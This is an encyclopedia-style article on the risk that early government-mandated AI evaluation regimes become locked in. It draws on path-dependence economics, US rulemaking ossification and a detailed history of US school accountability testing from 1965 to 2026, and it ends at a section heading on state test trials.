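# Lock-in of early evaluation regimes in AI regulation

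## Mandated evaluations and what it means for one to be locked in

Lock-in of early evaluation regimes is the possibility that the first tests governments require of AI systems will stay in force after better tests exist. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. For most of the field's history, researchers and companies chose which tests to run and could drop one whenever they liked. In the 2020s, New York City, China, the European Union and several US states began to require some form of testing. A mandated evaluation is one that a law or binding rule requires, or that legal permission depends on. An evaluation regime consists of the required test and its rules, testers, reporting and consequences.

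*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing does not yet have the marks of a science, such as instruments that give consistent results and that researchers refine over the years. Developers instead build benchmarks quickly and expect them to be obsolete within months. A rule that requires such a benchmark could easily remain in force after the benchmark is obsolete. But if regulators wait for the science to mature, untested systems stay in use.

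### What an AI evaluation looks like

A question benchmark might consist of 1,000 multiple-choice chemistry questions with an answer key. The tester asks the model every question, a program compares the answers with the key, and the score is the share the model got right.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal. For example, the tester might connect it to a practice server with a planted security flaw and give it an hour to find a password stored there. A script then checks whether the model found the password. Because the model can act differently on each attempt, the tester repeats the task, say twenty times, and reports the share of successes.

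Either score is only as good as its validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from it. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, give the example of a bar exam used as a proxy for legal reasoning. A model may pass the exam and still be poor at legal work. They also describe two ways a good benchmark can become less useful. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, which inflates its score. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that most models score near the maximum and the test no longer tells them apart.

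What is worth measuring can also change. Weidinger and colleagues recall that car safety policy first concentrated on drivers' errors, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists as well. So a "better" test may measure the same thing more accurately or measure something more important. Experts can usually settle disputes about accuracy with data, but disputes about what matters are partly political and may never end in agreement that the new test is better.

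Testing has also become expensive. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost 38,000 dollars in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. Anyone who has set up the equipment and hired the staff for one expensive test has a reason to keep using that test.

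### How a test becomes binding, and who can change it

Many required tests begin as voluntary ones. In 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the White House to "red team" their models, which means having testers attack them to find weaknesses. As Ho and colleagues recount, an executive order that October directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of certain high-risk models to share their red-team results. A 2024 memo on government purchasing directed federal agencies to write testing duties into their contracts with AI vendors.

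How firmly a test then sits depends on the kind of document that prescribes it.

| Level | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | A vote on an amending act, and usually an executive's signature |
| Regulation | The agency or ministry that the statute empowers | In the US, usually a published proposal, a period for public comments and a final rule, which courts can review |
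| Technical standard | A standards body, through committees of experts | Agreement in the committee, and a change to the law as well if the law cites one dated edition |
| Code of practice | The group that drafted it, often with a public authority's approval | A new round of drafting and approval |
| Guidance | The office that issued it | A new text |

One regime can span several of these levels. A statute may require only that a company test its system, while a standard or a guidance note supplies the method. Lock-in depends on the highest level that names the particular test. A legislature that writes a scoring formula into an act has to vote again to improve the formula.

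Requirements set at a low legal level are easy to change, but they may still persist. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued a memo telling agencies how to test AI that affects people's safety or rights. About a year later, under a new president, the same office issued a memo that replaced those two categories with a single one, "high-impact AI". Yet Ho and colleagues find that much of the testing scheme survived. Both memos require testing before deployment under conditions like those of real use, and monitoring afterwards. The law did not require the new administration to keep those duties, so their survival is not evidence of lock-in.

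### When a test counts as locked in

Call the test now in force the incumbent. It is locked in if four things are true:

1. A better test exists and is ready for use.
2. Informed people, including some with no stake in the new test, accept that it is better.
3. The incumbent stays in force anyway.
4. It stays because switching is costly or legally hard.

The fourth condition is the difficult one to establish, because old tests also survive for other reasons. Officials may disagree about what to measure, a company that sells the old test may lobby for it, or nobody may have reviewed it for years. The most telling sign of lock-in is a public record in which the regulator concedes the old test's faults but defends it on grounds of expense, procedure or the need to compare new results with old ones. Another sign is patching, where officials keep the old test but add correction factors, waivers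 or a second test. The best check is whether the regulator replaces the old test once switching becomes easier. If it does, the difficulty of switching was probably what kept the test in place; if it doesn't, the test survived for another reason.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The idea that an inferior option can win and then hold its place owes much to a 1989 article by the economist W. Brian Arthur. The article's model goes back to his 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

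Arthur imagines two technologies, A and B, and a long line of people who each need one. They arrive one at a time, choose, and keep what they chose. Half of them (the R-types) start out preferring A, the other half (the S-types) start out preferring B, and they arrive in random order. What a person gets from a technology also depends on how many people have already taken it up. If $n_A$ people have chosen A and $n_B$ have chosen B, the payoffs are:

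$$\text{R-type: } a_R + r\,n_A \text{ from A,} \quad b_R + r\,n_B \text{ from B}$$

$$\text{S-type: } a_S + s\,n_A \text{ from A,} \quad b_S + s\,n_B \text{ from B}$$

The inequalities $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$ express the two starting preferences. When $r$ and $s$ are positive, returns are increasing, meaning each new user makes the technology more attractive to the next.

At the start everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead, $d = n_A - n_B$, goes up or down by one at random, as if on the toss of a coin. But an S-type will give up B once A's popularity outweighs that preference, which happens when

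$$d > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

From then on both types choose A, so its lead can only grow. Likewise, R-types switch to B once $d < -(a_R - b_R)/r$. If the line is long enough, the lead is certain to cross one of these two barriers, and which one it crosses is a matter of chance. Suppose S-types switch to A when A is 4 ahead and R-types switch to B when B is 8 ahead. Then A takes the whole market with probability 8/12, or two-thirds, regardless of the technologies' long-run merits.

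A table from the 1989 article, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint, shows how the worse technology can win even when everybody has the same tastes. Some of its columns are:

| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

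The first person chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. The next person finds A at least as good as before and B still at 4, so they choose A too, as does everyone after them. After a hundred choices, A's payoff is 20, but B's would have been 34 if people had chosen it instead. A small subsidy for B would no longer change anything, because the next person is comparing 20 with 4.

Increasing returns are plausible for a required test. Each year of use lengthens the record of comparable scores, and firms and laboratories train people and build software around the test. But Arthur's model fits badly in one respect, because its adopters choose separately and nobody can move them all together, whereas a regulator can set a date on which everyone must switch.

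Mandated evaluations are closer to a looser case that Arthur describes and regards as the most common in practice. People adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it so thoroughly that better alternatives cannot get started. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. A test that was sensible for one year's AI systems but is poor for those of three years later would be a similar case.

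### The reply from Liebowitz and Margolis

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis answered that survival often shows only that nothing better was worth the cost of changing. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three claims that people tend to confuse when they say that history matters. The weakest is that an early choice persists and does no harm. The second is that the choice turned out badly, though nobody could have foreseen this, and that changing course would now cost more than it is worth. They call this regrettable but not inefficient. The strongest is that people failed to make a feasible and worthwhile improvement, and only this claim describes an error that someone could have remedied.

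They think errors of that last kind are rare in markets. In Arthur's table, the error occurs only if buyers cannot foresee how popular B would become and nobody owns B. An owner who expected a hundred users could cut the price for the first few and earn the money back later. The standard examples are also weaker than their reputation. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard is worse than its rival, the Dvorak layout. In home video, Sony's Betamax had a two-year start, but VHS, which could record for longer, was outselling it in the United States within months of launching there.

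This matters for the fourth condition above. Liebowitz and Margolis apply the term lock-in only where switching costs are not high. Under the four conditions, high switching costs are what make a test locked in, and whether the result is a mistake is a separate question. This wider definition suits law better, because much of the difficulty of changing a legal rule comes from procedures that legislators chose and could alter.

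Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is also weaker outside markets. Someone who invents a better video recorder can get rich by selling it, but a firm that must by law take an existing safety test cannot buy a better one as a substitute. They write that they are less confident that law escapes bad paths, because new law grows out of old law and cannot change as abruptly as a market can.

### Illustration 1: is the better test worth the switch?

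The figures here are invented. A regulator has an old test and a better one. The better test would be worth 4 million dollars a year, because it catches more unsafe systems and holds back fewer safe ones. Switching would cost 10 million once, for the legal procedure, new equipment and retraining. It would also break the run of comparable scores, and the regulator puts the value of an unbroken record at 6 million. Leaving aside interest, the switch pays if

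$$4 \times \text{years of useful life} > 10 + 6$$

that is, if the new test stays useful for more than four years. If it will last ten years, the gain is 40 million against a cost of 16 million, and a regulator who keeps the old test is making the sort of error that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare. If it will last two years, the gain is 8 million, and keeping the old test is the right decision even though everyone agrees that it is worse.

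Rapid progress in AI therefore makes the old test worse, but it also leaves each replacement less time to earn back its cost. If a simpler procedure and reusable equipment cut the 10 million to 1 million, the total cost falls to 7 million and the two-year test becomes worth adopting.

### How slowly rules change

US administrative lawyers have long disputed how large that procedural burden is. American agencies make most important regulations by "notice and comment", in which they publish a proposal, take comments from the public and then issue a final rule. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had come to weigh this process down, a condition lawyers call ossification, and that agencies had begun to look for ways around it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory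 Ossification* argues that if every revision means another burdensome rulemaking, an agency has less reason to revise existing rules or try out temporary ones. A significant US regulation takes four years on average, and a court challenge adds another year, according to figures from Bethany Davis Noll and Richard Revesz cited in Legal Planet's *Sidestepping Regulatory Ossification* (2019).

Empirical studies by political scientists and lawyers found less ossification than the theory had led people to expect. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior's agencies proposed and issued from 1950 to 1990. It compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in, and judged the evidence for a serious or widespread problem "mixed at best". In the later period, the agencies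 still issued historically large numbers of rules, and fairly quickly. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) had found a similar result for all active federal rule-writing agencies between 1983 and 2006. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) disputed the 2012 study's method, data and choice of period, and maintained that nothing in it undermined the thesis.

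Neither side of this exchange quite measures lock-in. An agency can issue many rules every year and still leave one outdated test alone for decades, and a revision that nobody proposed leaves no delay to measure. Evidence on revisions is more useful. *Dynamic Rulemaking*, whose co-authors include Wagner, West and McGarity, studied three agencies and counted 462 revisions to 183 original rules, or about two and a half each. It found that agencies have their own incentives to update rules, apart from any formal duty to review them. It seems that agencies can and do revise rules, and that any obstacle is specific to the particular rule.

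Procedure can also make some changes easier than others. In 2025 OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, complained of ossification in a memo and promised faster reviews, but only for actions that reduce or remove regulatory burdens, as The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports. The memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for most such reviews and 14 days for rules that are unlawful on their face. An agency can use this faster process to abolish a required test, but probably not to replace it with a better and more demanding one.

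### Illustration 2: a nine-month test and a two-year review

Suppose that a test gives useful results for 9 months after a regulator adopts it, and that the law allows a replacement only at a review every 24 months. If the regulator picks a fresh test at each review, each test will be out of date for the remaining 15 months, or 62.5 per cent of the time. During those months, the regime would fail the requirement that evidence about an AI system stay current, which Srivastava and Sah (2026) call "temporal validity" in *The AI Evaluability Gap*.

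In practice, the stale period could be longer. If choosing and approving the test takes 6 months, the test has only 3 useful months left when it comes into force, and is stale for 21 months out of 24. A yearly review with no such delay would cut the stale period to 3 months out of 12. Those stale months count as lock-in only if a better test was available during them and the review timetable prevented its adoption.

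Faster reviews alone would not be enough. At the first illustration's rate of 4 million dollars a year, a test that lasts 9 months yields 3 million, less than even the reduced switching cost of 7 million. A regulator with those costs would do better to skip most of its reviews, unless it could change the test's contents without the expense of a new procedure and a break in the record each time.

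## School accountability testing in the United States, 1965 to 2026

American schools have worked under some form of federal testing requirement since 1965, long enough to show which parts of an evaluation regime lawmakers change and which they keep. The states run the schools, and the federal government influences them through funding. Its largest school programme, Title I, pays for the education of disadvantaged pupils. A state that takes the money must meet federal conditions on standards, tests and reporting (Congressional Research Service, 2020). In principle, a state could refuse the money and drop the tests.

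### From a programme evaluation to a test for every pupil

The Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 created Title I and required a yearly evaluation, based on measurement, of the programmes it funded. Testing spread from there, partly through the states' own laws. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reports that at least 29 states had minimum competency tests by the end of the 1970s, and that pupils typically had to pass them to graduate.

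Congress went further in 1994, amending the act to require states to set standards for what pupils should know and to test reading and mathematics at least once in each of three grade spans. Many states were slow to comply, and frustration in Washington helped produce the No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001 with large majorities from both parties.

No Child Left Behind required reading and mathematics tests every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school. Each state chose its own tests and its own cut score, the mark at which a pupil counted as "proficient". The state then set yearly targets that rose from its 2002 proficiency rate to 100 per cent in 2014. Each school had to meet that year's target in both subjects, for its pupils as a whole and for each sizeable group: racial and ethnic groups, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities, and pupils still learning English.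 It also had to test 95 per cent of each group. A school that missed any target failed to make "adequate yearly progress". Repeated failure brought a public label, then the right of pupils to transfer, then tutoring, and finally state intervention, which could mean closure.

The targets were stricter on paper than in practice. When the target was 75 per cent, a school with 100 pupils would normally have needed 75 to be proficient. If it had only 50, it could still pass under a rule called Safe Harbor by cutting the number of non-proficient pupils by a tenth, which meant five more proficient pupils. California also added a margin for statistical error, which reduced the five to two. Ho and Polikoff report that two-thirds of California's schools used Safe Harbor to meet at least one target in 2011. In Kentucky, lenient technical choices in the law's early years meant that 75 per cent fewer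 schools failed than would have under stricter ones. Corrections like these are often a sign that a rule is locked in, since they soften the effect of the statute's target without changing the number.

### What Congress repealed and what it kept

Congress was due to renew the law in 2007 but did not do so until 2015. No state was going to reach 100 per cent proficiency by the 2014 deadline. In 2011 the Department of Education began to offer waivers, and more than forty states took them. A state with a waiver could push the deadline back to 2020 or aim instead to halve the share of non-proficient pupils within six years. In return, it had to add a measure of pupils' growth, concentrate on its weakest schools and evaluate teachers partly on test scores. That use of test scores became one of the most unpopular parts of the policy.

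The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 ended the federal targets and most of the sanctions. It left the tests nearly alone.

| | No Child Left Behind | Waivers, from 2011 | Every Student Succeeds Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and mathematics tests | Every year in grades 3 to 8, once in high school | The same | The same |
| Percentage proficient | The main measure | Still dominant in nearly all states | Still prominent; states may use average scores or an index |
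| Target | 100 per cent by 2014 | 100 per cent by 2020, or half the gap in six years | Each state sets its own |
| Pupils' growth | Left out, except in a pilot | Required in some form | Optional; nearly all states use it |
| Schools singled out | Any school that missed a target | At least 15 per cent | The lowest 5 per cent of Title I schools, high schools that graduate under 67 per cent, and schools with very low-scoring groups |
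| Consequences | A fixed federal sequence | State plans within federal rules | Mostly plans that districts write |

The 2015 act requires 17 tests over a pupil's school career, three of them in science, going by the list in Erwin's *Assessment 101*. The Congressional Research Service's *Educational Assessment and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act* (2017) notes that many of the testing requirements have not changed since No Child Left Behind, although states gained some flexibility in meeting them. The 2015 act also created a programme that let a few states try different tests.

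The sanctions, which were the part of the regime that people felt most, lasted about a decade, but the testing they were based on has continued for more than twenty years.

### Did the regime raise achievement?

To know whether pupils learned more, researchers need a test that schools have little reason to coach for. One such test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government has run since 1969. Only a sample of pupils takes it, typically about 1,750 in each state for a given grade and subject, and no pupil or school gets a score.

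No Child Left Behind applied to every state at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare with the rest. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) uses several kinds of evidence to get around this. Its best-known comparison is between states that had already introduced school accountability with consequences in the 1990s, where the federal law changed rather little, and states that had to build a system from nothing. If the law worked, NAEP scores should have risen further above their earlier trend in the second group than in the first.

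Dee and Jacob's companion article of 2011 estimated that the No Child Left Behind Act had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations by 2007. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread. An experiment in Tennessee that put young children in small classes raised third-grade reading scores by a similar amount, about 0.25.) The gains were concentrated among disadvantaged pupils and were particularly large for Hispanic pupils. International tests provide weak supporting evidence. Between 2003 and 2007, American fourth-graders gained 11 points in mathematics, compared with 4 in other rich countries.

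Dee and Jacob found that the law had no effect on reading achievement. This is awkward for its supporters, because the same study found that teachers had moved time from social studies and science to the tested subjects, particularly reading.

The mathematics gain seems solid to measurement specialists partly because it shows up on NAEP, where coaching for a state's own test helps little. Its cause is less clear. Dee and Jacob also found that the law raised school districts' spending by nearly $600 per pupil, without a matching rise in federal money, and this extra spending may explain some of the gain.

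An earlier study by Hanushek and Raymond of the state systems of the 1990s, described by Dee and Jacob, also makes it harder to credit the test itself. Some states only published each school's results, while others could also act on them, for instance by replacing a principal. NAEP scores improved significantly in the states that attached consequences, but the estimated effect of only publishing results was not statistically significant. If that pattern held after 2002, the best evidence for the regime supports the consequences for schools, which Congress later repealed, rather than the test.

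### Score inflation and Campbell's law

The gains looked much larger on the states' own tests than on NAEP because of score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in what the test is meant to measure. This explanation is most associated with Daniel Koretz, a testing specialist at Harvard who had earlier studied the question at the research organisation RAND.

Test scores can rise without cheating and without pupils knowing more overall, because a test covers only part of a subject. Suppose a mathematics curriculum has 100 skills and the state test draws on the same 30 every year. At first pupils have mastered 15 of the tested skills and 35 of the other 70. Their teachers notice the pattern and shift their lessons towards the tested skills. A few years later pupils have mastered 24 of the tested skills and 26 of the others. Their score has risen from 50 per cent to 80 per cent, but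 they still know 50 skills in total.

States often answer this worry by aligning the test closely with the curriculum. Koretz replied in Education Week (2008) that alignment does not help if teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusion people draw from the score. The problem also depends on how predictable the test is, because teachers can coach for this year's test only if they know something about what will be on it. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, Koretz (2005) recommends redesigning tests to limit inflation, setting targets that schools can reach, using several measures, and restoring a role for professional judgement.

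Predictability is hard to remove from a test, partly because people want to compare one year's results with the next. The Texas state test reused some questions from year to year so that statisticians could keep its difficulty constant, and its format and content changed little. An unbroken record of comparable scores is a reason to keep an old test, but keeping the test the same also makes it worse, because it is easy to coach for.

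The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people rely on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to measure. Score inflation is an example of the first effect, and the loss of time for science and social studies is an example of the second. In *20 Years Ago, NCLB Kinda, Sorta Worked. That's the Problem*, Hess (2022) similarly compares NCLB's testing to an X-ray of the schools, and says that using the X-ray to decide which schools were failing gave people a reason to tamper with it.

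#### Kentucky

Kentucky introduced a demanding test in the early 1990s and attached consequences to it. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but slipped slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus". *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

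Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose later, between 1994 and 1998. Critics wondered whether the state had left more pupils with disabilities out of the sample, but *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that a check of the excluded pupils' state results upheld the gain. So the first two years' gains were probably mostly inflation, and some real improvement followed.

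#### Texas

The Texas system was the main model for No Child Left Behind. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and the state used the scores in judging teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a RAND study by Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), compared Texas's gains on its own test with its gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of pupils. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the country as a whole. The gap between black and white pupils shrank greatly on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP.

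Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Between 1992 and 1996, Texas's NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, depending on the group of pupils, substantially more than scores nationwide. The gain on the state test was again larger.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the other two, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) But a school's average on the state test had almost no relation to its average on any of the three, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.21. The schools came from one part of the state, and the researchers declined to generalise from them. They also could not prove that coaching was the cause, although it fitted what Texas teachers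 reported.

The paper appeared in October 2000, two weeks before the presidential election. Earlier that year another RAND team had praised Texas's results on NAEP. The two reports addressed different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes them as in direct conflict. The first team asked how Texas compared with other states after allowing for differences in their pupils, and the second asked whether gains on the state test were real. Texas could do fairly well on NAEP and still have inflated scores on its own test. Congress had the second team's warning more than a year before it passed a law on the Texas model.

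#### How large the gap is across the country

*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate. It compared state and NAEP trends from 2009 to 2024, allowing for error in both, and found that state tests overstated improvement relative to NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. An earlier estimate, for 26 states from 2003 to 2005, was 0.08.

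If a gap of 0.05 continued for ten years, it would reach 0.25, about the size of the mathematics gain that Dee and Jacob attribute to the law. Some of the gap may simply reflect differences in the material that state tests and NAEP cover. Reardon and colleagues put the correlation between the two sets of trends at 0.74 to 0.83. State tests therefore indicate fairly well which states are improving faster, but they are a poor measure of how much those states have improved.

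### The growth pilot of 2005

Even when test scores are accurate, the percentage of pupils who are proficient is a poor measure of a school, because it depends heavily on who enrols. A school gets no credit for a pupil who arrives three years behind and makes up two of them, but it does get credit for one who arrives ahead and learns nothing. The measure also rewards schools for concentrating on "bubble kids", the pupils just below the cut score.

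In 2005 the Department of Education started a pilot that let approved states count growth in pupils' scores as well as proficiency. In a typical version, a pupil below the cut score counted towards the school's target if they were on course to reach the cut score within a few years. Suppose the cut score is 300 and a pupil scores 220, with four years to catch up. The pupil needs to gain 20 points a year, so the school gets credit if they score 245 the next year, although they are still 55 points short. Fifteen states eventually joined, but all of them had to keep the goal of 100 per cent proficiency by 2014, and the pilot did not change the tests.

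States gradually adopted measures of individual pupils' growth. About half did so after the 2011 waivers loosened the statute's requirements, and 47 states and Washington, DC, use one under the 2015 act, according to the count that Ho and Polikoff cite. This timing is what one would expect if the statute had been keeping the old measure in place.

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 lets states measure achievement with average scores or an index instead of the percentage of students who are proficient, yet most states have kept the percentage, probably because it is familiar. Cost is an unlikely reason, because states can calculate an average from the same answer sheets. Ho and Polikoff quote a 2017 evaluation of NAEP's proficiency levels, which specialists had criticized since the 1990s. The evaluation concluded that the levels had become reasonable to use "by virtue of familiarity".

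Growth measures also gave states a new reason to test every year, because measuring a pupil's progress since last year requires a score from last year. Going back to the 1994 rule, with a test once every few grades, would now remove the measure that most experts prefer.

### The test consortia of 2010

In 2010 the federal government made a more ambitious attempt to change state testing by replacing the tests themselves. It gave roughly 350 million dollars to two groups of states, the Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) and Smarter Balanced. Each group was to write a common test that required more reasoning and writing than most state tests did. Both tests were based on the Common Core, a set of shared standards that most states had just adopted.

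At the peak, around 2011, about 45 states belonged to PARCC, Smarter Balanced or both. By 2016 about 20 used either test. By the mid-2020s around ten states still used Smarter Balanced, and none gave a test under the PARCC name, though several had kept some of its questions. Many states left because the Common Core had become a political liability, and others objected to the length and price of the tests. A smaller venture, the New Standards Project, had also declined in the 1990s. It built tests around extended tasks and had 17 states and six city districts at its height. But some states wanted their own standards, and the project had underestimated the time and money that such tests take.

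The consortia failed to establish a common test, even though states were able to give up their old ones. Reardon and colleagues report that only 34 of 204 combinations of state, grade and subject kept a comparable scale from 2013 to 2015, because so many states were switching to new tests. Even when fewer states are switching, between a quarter and a half of the combinations change scale in any two-year period. By 2019, half the states used a college entrance exam, the SAT or the ACT, in high school. The Department of Education approved this even though specialists doubted that the exams matched state standards.

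States often replace their tests, even when this breaks the record of results, but the format that federal law prescribes has stayed the same. Nearly every pupil in a state takes the same test every year, and the state sorts the results into levels such as "proficient". The current regulation, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), lets a state use several shorter tests during the year instead of one at the end, but only if they produce a single overall score.

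### What kept the annual test

The main defence of testing nearly every pupil is that a school can have good results overall while its poor or disabled pupils learn very little. A sample the size of NAEP's can't show this because it contains too few pupils from any one school. Ravitch, Forte and colleagues debated the issue in *Policy Dialogue* in 2022. Denise Forte, then interim head of the Education Trust, a group that campaigns for poor and minority pupils, said that the law had ended the days of not knowing whether every pupil was getting the support they needed. Forte also wanted other measures alongside the state test.

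The second argument for a common test is comparability. If each district chose its own test, parents could not tell whether a school in one town did better than a school in the next, and a district could pick a test that made its schools look good. EdTrust's *Why do assessments matter for equity?* points out that the 2015 act requires comparable information on whether all pupils are meeting the state's standards.

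Diane Ravitch, a historian of education who once served on NAEP's governing board, answered that policymakers can already learn what they need to know about states, cities and groups of pupils from NAEP. Ravitch considers the annual tests useless for teaching because results arrive months later and teachers never see which questions a pupil got wrong. Princess Moss of the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, added that the tests cover too narrow a set of skills and crowd out subjects such as music.

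Much of this disagreement is about purpose. Ravitch is right that a score in the autumn does little for a pupil who took the test in the spring. But NAEP could not replace the state tests for someone who wants to know how poor pupils in a particular school are doing. Nobody in the exchange describes a better test for the same purpose, so on this evidence the annual test does not meet the first two conditions for lock-in. The defenders' third argument, based on gains in mathematics, is weaker than it looks because those gains came while the sanctions were in force.

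Politics also made the sanctions easier to remove than the tests. During the debate over the 2015 act, Chester Finn, a former federal education official, wrote in Education Next's *NCLB Accountability is Dead; Long Live ESEA Testing* that educators who disliked consequences and conservatives who disliked orders from Washington could together remove the federal sanctions. He expected them to do so, and thought the sanctions had done more harm than good. Far fewer people were set on removing the tests. Finn called annual testing, with results published by school and by group, the best feature of the old law.

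The pandemic created an opportunity to end annual testing. When schools closed in spring 2020, the federal government let states skip that year's tests. In 2021 it allowed shorter tests, remote tests and later dates, and afterwards it returned to the usual rules. Preserving an unbroken series of scores cannot have been the main reason to resume, because the missed year had already interrupted it. But the statute still required the tests, and Congress did not reconsider it.

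Slow lawmaking accounts for some of the persistence. Congress took fourteen years to replace No Child Left Behind, eight of them after the renewal was due, and for the last four the Department of Education ran much of the system by waiver. The 100 per cent target can fairly be described as locked in during that time, because hardly anyone defended it on its merits, yet it stayed in the statute until Congress passed a new one.

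### The calls of 2025 and 2026 to restore accountability

Test scores stopped rising in the 2010s and fell further during the pandemic, which has led many people to think better of the No Child Left Behind Act. Fordham Institute's *Fewer Children Left Behind* (2019) had already made the case for the law, describing rising results in the years it was in force followed by a "Lost Decade". By late 2025 this view had spread, and Chalkbeat's *Would more emphasis on high-stakes testing help address America's learning woes?* (2025) called it a wave of nostalgia. Martin West, a Harvard professor, told a Senate hearing that year that the old approach had real flaws but "produced results". Oregon passed a law tightening oversight of its schools.

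In 2026, figures from Stanford showed that pupils in a third of school districts were reading a full grade level below the districts' 2015 levels. The New York Times reported that the figures had encouraged calls for something like the old law. Margaret Spellings, who had run the 2005 growth pilot as education secretary, wanted to restore "the muscle of accountability". Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat considering a 2028 presidential run, said that his party had abandoned standards and had to return to them.

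The evidence for these calls is mixed. Chalkbeat found a good case that more pressure on schools could raise mathematics scores, a less clear one for reading, and little research on whether the 2015 act caused the recent decline. Jennifer Jennings, a Princeton professor who has studied the old law, doubts that its gains could be repeated. They came when schools went from very little accountability to a great deal, and schools today already have a moderate amount.

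Reviving the sanctions would cost little, because every state still gives the tests they would be based on. But it would also raise the stakes of those tests again, which would increase the incentive to coach students for them.

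## The federal waivers for innovative school tests

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 kept the annual tests but let states try out replacements. Under its Innovative Assessment Demonstration Authority, the US Department of Education can allow a state to give a new test in some of its schools, use those results instead of the old test's, and then extend the new test to the whole state. The Department approved seven states between 2018 and August 2026. Two of them withdrew, two had barely begun by late 2026, and North Carolina got furthest.

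### The procedure

The programme's final rule, the U.S. Department of Education's *Every Student Succeeds-Innovative Assessment Demonstration Authority* (2016), requires a state to get this waiver only if it wants to give a new test in part of the state and excuse the pupils there from the old one. A state does not need the waiver to replace its test outright, or to try a new test on pupils who also take the old one.

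Any state education department could apply, alone or in a group of up to four states. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, limited the programme to seven states for its first three years. The US Department of Education could admit more only after its research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, had published a progress report.

States in the programme are exempt from the usual rules that all pupils take the same test and that the test cover every grade and subject. The old test must still cover any grades and subjects that the new one leaves out. Pupils in the trial schools therefore skip the old test wherever the new one replaces it, and everyone else still takes it.

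Most of the other requirements still apply. Under the current regulation, *Demonstration authority application requirements* (eCFR), a state can change how it reaches a pupil's result, but the new test must follow the state's standards for each pupil's grade and produce one overall result per pupil per year. The 95 per cent participation rule still applies in each trial school, and the results count in the state's judgement of the school.

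The new test's results must also be comparable with the old test's, both for pupils as a whole and for each group. The state has to check this every year in one of five ways:

1. All pupils in the trial schools take both tests at least once in each span of grades (3 to 5, 6 to 8, and high school), though not necessarily in the same year.
2. A representative sample of those pupils takes both tests in the same year.
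3. Questions from the old test make up a significant portion of the new one.
4. Questions from the new test make up a significant portion of the old one.
5. The state proposes another method that is equally rigorous.

The first two methods bring back some of the double testing that the waiver is meant to avoid, and the third builds the new test partly from the old one.

A trial can last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and by the end the state must use the new test everywhere. A state that started with 10 of its 100 districts would need to add 22 or 23 a year to reach all of them in the fifth year. If at any point the state cannot show that the new test is comparable, or that it has a good plan for going statewide, the Secretary of Education must withdraw the permission, and every district goes back to the old test. The programme does not require a state to show that the old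 test is as good as the new one.

### Six trials in five states

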